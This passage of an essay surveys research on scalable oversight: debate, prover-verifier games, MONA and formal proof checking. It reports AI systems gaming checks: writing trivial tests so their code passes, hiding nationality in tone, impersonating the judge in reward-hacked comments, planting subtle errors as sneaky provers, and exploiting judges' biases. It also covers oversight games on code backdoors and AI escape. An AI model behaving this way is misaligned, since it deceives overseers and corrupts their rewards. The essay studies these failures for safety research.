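They also prove that nobody can do much better without new assumptions. If the best decomposition of a claim has the same ρ at every split, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box must ask it on the order of ρ^*d* questions to find a flaw reliably. The debaters can answer most of these by predicting what people would say, so this is mainly a lower bound on the debaters' work. For the million-step proof, the bound is about a million questions. Doubly-efficient debate needs only slightly more work than that, so no other protocol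 of this kind could save much.

This result strengthens the case for a cap by showing that some true claims need a lot of resources under every black-box protocol, however well designed. But protocols that use some knowledge of how people judge might need fewer.

### Experiments with small models

None of these theorems shows how many real questions have stable arguments, or whether training would find the strategies they describe. In *When Debate Fails*, presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models.

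They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model debated whether a proposed answer was correct, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and trained the prover after every fifth batch. This schedule follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator, Bob, several times for each update to the prover, Alice, so that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy.

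Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities showed no steady improvement. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate, the three-billion-parameter prover produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

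Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't automatically lead to strategies that models can learn, and argue that this is more than a matter of scale. But the results fit a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to play the game. The provers couldn't split claims sensibly, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a prover splits them strategically. The judges were also much stronger than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for judges who are weaker. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their debates were shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation.

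Irving said in the 2025 discussion that experiments since the original physics debates had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that his team hoped to build datasets to probe them. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and a high standard for success. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of UK AISI's safety case, proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence that one proof is more natural would look like.

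## Experiments on the cost of requiring checkable answers

Theorems can bound what a judge can check, but they can't show how much accuracy a real model loses when developers train it to be checkable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured such a loss in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) and called it a *legibility tax*. In their experiment, which was simpler than a debate, one model wrote a solution to a problem and a much smaller model judged it.

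### Training a model to convince a small judge

The problems were grade-school math word problems with known answers. The judge's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as that of the prover, the model that wrote the solutions. The prover's instructions assigned it one of two roles. The *helpful* prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the judge, and the *sneaky* prover for wrong solutions that convinced it.

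Each round of training had two steps:

1. The judge learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples that the prover had written in earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised both roles against that judge, until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

Both models then went back to their starting state, and only the collection of examples carried over. As the collection gained more of the sneaky prover's tricks, the judge became harder to fool. Early on, a wrong solution could score well by speculating about a lemonade seller's relatives instead of counting the glasses. Later wrong solutions contained a single small error. In one, a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and the rooms measure 1,150 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it uses four gallons when three are enough. The remaining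 steps follow correctly from that error.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

They then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 verdicts. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness than on those from the original model. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate over successive rounds of training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. Training against a small model had also made the solutions clearer to people, which surprised the researchers.

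However, the helpful prover never became as accurate as the prover trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively, so requiring checkable solutions reduced the number of correct answers by a quarter.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might be too pessimistic. The prover worked out the answer in the same text it used to convince the judge, so any pressure to write clearly also constrained its reasoning. The same network also played both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the network was learning to give wrong answers in the sneaky role. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to write clearly, and training a second to turn its working into a readable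 justification.

### Separate models for solving and explaining

Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, tried this with small models. They trained a seven-billion-parameter solver only to give correct answers, then froze it. A translator, which started from the same base model, rewrote the solver's working for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. The translator had to keep the solver's answer even if it was wrong. In its sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and argued for a different one.

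| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver, after translation | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both goals, as in the older method | 22.3% |

Translation changed the score by about one problem. The older method trains one network both to solve problems and to make its solutions convincing, so an update that makes solutions more convincing can also make the answers worse. Freezing the solver prevents this. The result suggests that at least part of the loss of accuracy came from training one model for two goals rather than from a conflict between being right and being checkable. The remaining drawback is the computation needed to train a second model and run it whenever somebody wants to check an answer.

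The 56.9% doesn't show that the translations were checkable. The translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and required the translation to end with it, so accuracy could hardly fall. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and the one example they print gives reason for doubt. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the translator worked out 126 books for today, added 42 and gave the correct answer, 168. After eight rounds, it worked out the 126 and then just stated 168. The sneaky translator's final version also worked out the 126, but then gave 126 as the answer. Training had removed the addition, the only step that showed why 168 was right and 126 was wrong. Kim and Lee count the shorter version as an improvement because it gets straight to the point.

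The 22.3% is also a shaky baseline. Kim and Lee used different models from Kirchner and colleagues, changed several details of the training, and stopped it in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They suggest the score may also be low because their version of the older method made the model write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator could start from the solver's complete working. If that was the main cause, a single model allowed to reason before writing its proof might avoid much of the tax. They leave this comparison to future work.

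### Why these experiments do not test for a cap

Almost every grade-school problem has a short solution that an adult can check, so the three ways an answer can fail to be checkable matter little here. The answers that Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover missed therefore had winning arguments, which the prover failed to learn for other reasons. Both experiments measured an oversight tax. Whether that tax was large or zero, there could still be a cap on harder questions.

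Both teams also had an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues used it to reward the prover and train the judge, while Kim and Lee's solver learned from the key alone. So translation avoids the tax by dropping the first premise of the argument for a cap, that an answer earns reward only if an argument for it convinces the judge. For questions with no answer key, the solver would need another source of reward. If that source were the judge's verdicts on the translations, the solver would again have a reason to prefer answers that are easy to defend.

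Kirchner and colleagues ran one variation closer to the first premise. They rewarded the prover only for the judge's score and used the answer key just to train the judge. After enough training, the prover usually found wrong solutions that the judge scored highly, and its accuracy fell below 20%. They added these failures to the judge's training examples and started again. In later rounds the collapse generally took longer, and with some judges it never happened during the training run. With a weak judge, then, the first problem to appear was a lack of soundness, since the prover earned reward for wrong answers long before anyone could study which right answers it was missing.

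### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many current models write out their working before they answer. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep this working readable, and it can drift into a mixture of languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested adding a reward for staying in one language. On a model with seven billion parameters, the added reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

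The cost can be much higher if the reader needs a language in which the model has had little practice. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, asked questions in eleven languages and made models reason in a requested language by writing the first sentence of the reasoning for them. These are the results for a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Questions | Reasoning in the requested language, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
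|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics (MGSM) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

The model lost a third of its correct answers in competition mathematics. It lost none in grade-school mathematics, where the other five models tested lost between about 2 and 7 percentage points. Extra training on as few as 100 examples made a smaller model much better at staying in the requested language, but its accuracy still suffered. Requiring a particular language doesn't rule out any proofs, since a proof that works in English also works in Thai, but the models were worse at finding it in Thai.

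In two experiments from 2026, training for better reasoning did not reduce accuracy. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format, with candidate moves, likely continuations and each side's chances of winning. They then trained one copy only to find the best move, and another to also make accurate claims in its analysis. With a model of eight billion parameters, the first copy found the best move 53.4% of the time and the second 53.6%. The first copy's estimates of the chance of winning were off by 45 percentage points on average, and the second's by 22. The first copy chose the move that its own analysis rated highest in 72% of positions, and the second in 98%.

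But Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than the models, checked these claims, and a weak judge could not have supplied the same rewards. The experiment shows that a model can explain itself accurately without playing worse, given a strong and reliable checker.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used a looser standard. They removed the answer from a model's written reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the original question and once without. If the second model reached the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model with rewards only for correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding rewards for sufficient reasoning and for reasoning that affects the model's own answer improved both properties,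 and accuracy matched that of ordinary training.

The requirement may have done little harm partly because the model often didn't need its written reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning ended up vague and had little influence on the answer, a copy of the model that answered directly did about as well, so changing the reasoning is unlikely to hurt performance much. The standard is also lenient, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because reasoning can pass with important steps missing.

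Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening parts of solutions by twelve stronger ones and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. Solutions from the more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the twelve for helpfulness. However, Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and was also among the four most accurate, so a model can do well on both. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's ability and how informative its reasoning is. The models differ in many ways besides readability, so neither comparison shows what any of them would lose by becoming easier to follow.

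### Rewarding only steps that a judge approves in advance

Readable reasoning doesn't help much if the plan itself is beyond the judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied a stricter rule at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with everything that follows, so at step *i* the agent learns to maximise the total

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

where *r* is the reward at each step and *T* is the last step. An agent can therefore learn a plan that nobody understands because it ends in a high score. Under MONA, the agent maximises only *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the judge's forecast of how useful the step will be later. What actually happens afterwards doesn't count, so there is no reward for a step whose purpose the judge can't see.

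In one of the three MONA experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. An AI trained without restrictions is therefore a misleading benchmark when it has learned to exploit its reward, because its higher reward can hide worse work.

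The second experiment did cap the model's performance. A model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA, it scored roughly as well as anyone could without using nationality. More computing power would not have raised that score, but the researchers had set that limit deliberately, and it ruled out only decisions they wanted to prevent.

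The third experiment varied the quality of the judge's forecasts. In a small grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. It could cheat by using one block to obstruct the camera and then scoring twice. With accurate forecasts, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the job properly. With poor forecasts, it often failed unless it could also learn from rewards several steps ahead, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues still found a setting in between that worked, even with very noisy forecasts. In this grid world, a poor judge therefore made good performance harder to achieve, but still possible.

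Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to cap what an agent can do in other cases. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players thought was a blunder until it proved brilliant. The researchers think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human judge would have approved it in advance. None of their experiments included a good strategy of this kind, so they did not measure how much performance an agent would lose by being unable to learn one.

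A judge could come to approve of Move 37 by watching strong players finish the game, as in the Go example used to explain debate. Judging a move by its result is safe in Go because the final score can be trusted. MONA rules out this kind of evidence because it can reward the behaviour MONA is supposed to prevent. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the result determined the reward. The model went back to signalling nationality through its tone.

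## Whether the cost grows as AI becomes more capable

A supervised AI that always stays a little behind is a much smaller problem than one that falls further behind every year. The third premise of the argument for a cap is that the share or the value of uncheckable correct answers rises with capability. The extra work needed to make answers checkable could rise too. There are three possibilities:

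- The extra work could be a constant factor. For example, a checkable answer might always take ten times as much computation as an unchecked one.
- The factor could grow, say from ten for today's AI to 1,000 for a later one.
- The set of excluded answers could grow. A later AI might find more correct answers that have no winning argument, and no amount of computation would make those checkable.

Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every year. If the supervised AI always needs ten times as much computing power as an unrestricted one, it reaches each ability a little over three years later, and this delay never gets longer. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the delay is about ten years. If the requirement excludes an answer altogether, the supervised AI never reaches it, however much computing power the developer has.

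### Two models of a growing factor

In doubly-efficient debate, for example, where Alice writes out every step, the overhead grows slowly. For a computation of *T* steps, it is a factor proportional to log *T*. If the unknown constant of proportionality is 1, the factor is about 20 for a million steps and about 40 for a trillion.

That model assumes a computation already divided into steps people can judge, but experts seldom reason in such steps. Suppose an expert's concepts form *k* layers, and explaining a claim takes five simpler claims from the layer below. An argument for a layperson who needs everything explained down to the bottom layer then has 5^*k* parts.

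| Change | Factor | Delay if computing power doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| From a million steps to a million million, with overhead proportional to log *T* | 20 → 40 | 4.3 → 5.3 years |
| From four layers of concepts to eight | 625 → 390,625 | 9.3 → 18.6 years |

In the first model, the delay grows by one year when the computation becomes a million times longer. In the second, it grows by 2.3 years with each new layer.

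The judge doesn't have to read all 390,625 parts. If Bob can tell which claim is wrong at each layer, Alice expands only that one, and the debate covers 40 claims. But if he can't, somebody has to search for the flaw. If a claim fails whenever any of its five subclaims fails, Li and colleagues' lower bound for black-box protocols is also on the order of 5^*k*.

The bound grows much more slowly when each claim has more support than it needs. Suppose Alice has five lines of support for each claim and any three are enough. An adversary then has to make three of the five false to overturn the claim, so ρ, which measures how far errors in subclaims can affect the verdict, drops from 5 to 5/3. Over eight layers, the bound drops from 390,625 to about 60.

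The log *T* model suits work that consists of many steps people already know how to judge, such as screening thousands of studies for obvious flaws. Mathematics has many layers of concepts, but a textbook explains each concept once and then reuses it. If each of eight layers contains 50 concepts, explaining them all takes 400 explanations and 2,000 simpler claims. The 5^*k* model fits better where the explanation has to start over for each case, as it might for a doctor's reading of an unusual scan. Some expert knowledge comes from experience and doesn't reduce to anything simpler. If AI systems accumulate more of this knowledge, requiring checkable arguments will exclude more answers.

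No published study appears to have measured how many layers real expertise has, or how many simpler claims each layer needs. The formulas show how much depends on those numbers, but we can't use them to determine which model describes the knowledge of future AI.

### Why the gap could widen or narrow

The requirement could limit AI more as AI improves, because people's abilities stay roughly constant. Today's language models learned many of their concepts from human writing, but an AI that learns mainly from its own experience may develop concepts that nobody has named. Each of these could add a layer between the AI and its judge. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he expects some kind of "phase shift" between human-level AI and superintelligence, and that all of today's data comes from before it. If so, the requirement could become much more limiting later, even if its effect looks constant today.

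However, stronger AI should also be better at arguing and at finding flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but also become better critics. Whether the judge's task gets harder depends on which effect is larger.

A stronger debater would probably have avoided some past failures. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters quoted from a passage that the judge couldn't see. Most wrong verdicts came from poor play by the debater with the correct answer, mainly poor choices of quotations. However, better debating would help less in the 26 cases where the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and the 25 where the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence.

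The judge was the main problem in some other debates. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 24 debates in which the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong side. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made its own logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to take this into account. With a judge like this, an answer can lose even when the argument for it is sound and simple.

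Judges could improve too. People might use a model they have already checked to judge a somewhat stronger one, then use that model to judge the next. Each check has to be right, because a model that passes when it should have failed goes on to judge its successor.

### Measurements at different gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied such chains using games between language models of different strengths, in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. A player rated 400 Elo points above another is expected to win about ten games out of eleven. The researchers then gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game, and estimated how those ratings change with general ability.

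An example with invented numbers shows how a chain can help. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an AI of equal general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If the AI is 800 points more capable, the overseer is 400 points short and succeeds 9% of the time. With three intermediate models, each of the four steps covers 200 points, so the overseer at each step has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time. All four steps succeed 33% of the time. Adding a fifth step slightly lowers the overall success rate because it adds another chance to fail.

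For a general gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
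| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fall as the capability gap widens, and the one for debate approaches 50%. Debate still seems to do far better than the others at this gap, but a judge who tossed a coin would also be right half the time, so the verdict would carry almost no information.

The trend lines for debate are more encouraging. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not do better against the judge. Two other sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much as they became more capable. This suggests that improving the judge helps. But Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to results from simple games and assumed that the ratings never level off. They also measured wrong verdicts, so their results don't show how many correct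 answers lack a winning argument.

Elasky and colleagues compared five pairs of models on problems with known answers. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

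| Debater and judge | Problems | Share each solved alone | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |

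The critic helped in the two pairs with the widest gaps, so a wide gap doesn't by itself make debate fail. It also helped in the pair with the narrowest gap, although the gain there shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected correct ones about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated success from failure. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections for itself. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed from the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. It summarised what the critic wrote instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two widest gaps involved logic problems,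 so the type of problem may explain part of the pattern.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* kept the debaters the same and varied the judge. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but a Gemma model with four billion parameters fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

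The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, because a judge close to their level has little to learn from them and a much weaker one can't evaluate their arguments. The human judges don't quite fit this pattern, since they were presumably the furthest behind and still improved. People and models also differ in ways other than ability, and the study did not directly vary the ability gap.

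### Errors the judge makes consistently

Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most judges share, and a debater can learn to exploit that mistake. Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI presented research on this problem in London in March 2026. The organisers' summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that he found debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge, but it gives no figures.

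Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured such an effect in people. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, and 369 participants each read one debate and chose the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device:

- repeating an early piece of information so that it dominated the judge's thinking
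- adding length
- using jargon
- using fallacies that people tend to overlook

These devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Speaking order mattered more. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues told the models which devices to use and kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge. So the study shows that these devices can sway people, but not how often debaters would learn to use them in training.

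Voudouris and two co-authors have argued that juries with varied members might reduce the problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested juries of people and of AI models. When people voted after a debate, and the votes of more confident people counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When juries of seven, drawn at random from five AI models, discussed a debate they had read, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Discussion among seven copies of one model did not help. But the members of the varied juries were also assigned different personalities, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

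Developers could also use only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot judge confidently. In the same human experiments, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded 72% of the verdicts. Training this way would reward fewer wrong answers but leave many more correct answers unrewarded.

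Irving's (2025) theoretical proposal, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes a similar trade. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore replace the judge's answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives every such change.

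In a comment, Wei Dai worried that this might exclude a great deal. Suppose the judge knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob are debating one particular program. Bob needs to replace only the answers that bear on that program, a tiny share of all possible answers. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the judge's knowledge.

Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, but it suggests one way the set of excluded answers could grow. As an AI's knowledge becomes more specialised, the human judgements it depends on may make up a smaller share of the questions people normally answer, and that share could eventually fall below ε. Measuring ε against the questions that come up in debates would avoid this, but debaters may steer towards strange questions on which people are usually wrong. A low error rate on everyday questions would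 then offer little protection.

When Wei Dai asked how to choose ε, Irving replied that more careful human answers could sometimes help estimate it. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until it began to hold back useful work, then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing". It would limit how much oversight holds back useful work, but would give up some protection against human error.

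### Training against a judge that does not improve

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Tom Reed, objected that superhuman Go programs cause no catastrophe. Irving replied that a Go program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon becomes a bad player. It learns moves that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving noticed something similar when he was an amateur of about 1-dan strength: he got worse when he played too often against much weaker people.

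In self-play, the opposing debater improves during training, but the judge may not. Once the AI can exploit the judge's mistakes, further training may make its answers worse rather than just fail to improve them.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on competition-style mathematics using verdicts from a smaller, fixed judge model. With no critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time.

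They then trained the model to play both solver and critic, with each role trying to win over the same judge. Accuracy now stayed near its peak for much longer. The best results on new problems were:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The oversight tax, meaning the shortfall relative to training on the known answers, was 4.7 percentage points without debate and 2.6 with it. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, but this did not cap the performance of the model it supervised. Debate slowed training because only half of each batch trained the solver and the learning rate had to be a quarter as high.

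To widen the gap between the model and the judge, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The model learned to exploit this weaker judge sooner. Extending the debate by letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The researchers tested only two strengths of judge, so the results don't show how much more debate a much wider gap would require.

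Without a word limit, the critic also exploited the judge by writing at great length, and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. In a separate test, the critic learned to recognise correct solutions when rewarded directly for doing so, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest the judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent.

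How much slowdown developers can accept depends partly on competition. Irving told 80,000 Hours that developers might be able to use methods that are 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause of at least a few months. He gave this range to illustrate a significant but not fatal slowdown, and had not measured it for any method. He thought such methods would be hard to adopt in a race between companies, but that even a little government coordination could make it possible. A constant factor of ten is at the top of his range. The log *T* model starts above it, with a factor of 20 for a million steps, and a pause of a few months would not make a factor of 390,625 acceptable.

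## Ways to use correct answers that a judge cannot follow

Developers might still find another reason to reward an answer if people can't follow any argument for it. The fourth premise of the argument for a capability cap is that no other trustworthy source of reward exists, but this is already false for mathematical theorems.

### Proof checkers as judges

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. He did not publish a proof that people could read. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half.

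A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proof. It contains a few axioms and rules of logic, and it accepts a step only if those rules allow it, regardless of how Claude found the step. The proof is therefore a certificate in the sense used to define NP.

People then have to trust the kernel, but not the AI or the 17 million lines. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the main theorems rely only on three standard axioms. This matters because an author who slips in an extra axiom can prove almost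 anything.

So Lean can check the proof, though no person can. Making a proof checkable in this way can take a modest amount of extra work. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and writing and verifying the Lean version took another 17, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). That is an oversight tax of about a fifth, measured in hours. The tax in computation may differ, since the number of agents may have changed.

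Proofs without this check are less reliable. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in the collection that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI soon withdrew three, all from a group without Lean proofs. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

### Stating the goal formally

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Suppose an AI has to write a program that sorts a list, and the formal goal requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this goal. To exclude it, somebody has to add a requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

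People had written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how their project added it to Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checkers confirmed with two independent comparison tools that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

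With other results it is easy to credit Lean with more than it has checked. The textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, which are square grids of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications. In October 2026, a proof from an OpenAI model showed that better methods can bring the exponent as close to 9/4 as anyone likes. On 24 November OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that no method can go below 9/4. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, and Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* both describe what the Lean version covers, but they disagree about division:

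| Claim | Formalised in Lean? |
|---|---|
| The exponent is 9/4 for methods that only add, subtract and multiply. | Yes |
| The exponent is still 9/4 if methods may also divide. | Yes, according to Kasanmascheff; no, according to Mediafax |
| For every *n* from 2 upwards, any method needs at least ½*n*^(9/4) multiplications or divisions. | No |

The last claim is much more specific than the others because it sets a minimum of 500 million multiplications or divisions for two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices. The exponent only describes how the work grows as the matrices get larger, not how much any one size requires. The disagreement about division matters less, at least for real and complex numbers, because Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that division doesn't lower the exponent for them.

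A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean code often assumes stricter limits on how quickly certain functions change, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the code contains a real solution. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. If a model is rewarded only for whether Lean accepts its code, its training doesn't encourage it to make the written explanation match.

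Most questions outside mathematics and programming have no formal statement. For example, nobody can define in Lean what makes a contract serve a client well. An AI could draft a definition, but a person would have to judge whether it captures what the client wants. That may be far easier than checking the contract, since the definition might fill one page and the contract thousands. But if the definition leaves something out, the AI can earn its reward with a contract that harms the client in that respect.

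### Correct proofs that nobody understands

The paper on matrix multiplication contained a second result that OpenAI had not announced. Its argument relies on a different problem, checking whether a list contains any repeats. The model proved that circuits of simple logic gates need work that grows faster than the length of the list. All earlier limits of this kind had grown only in proportion to that length.

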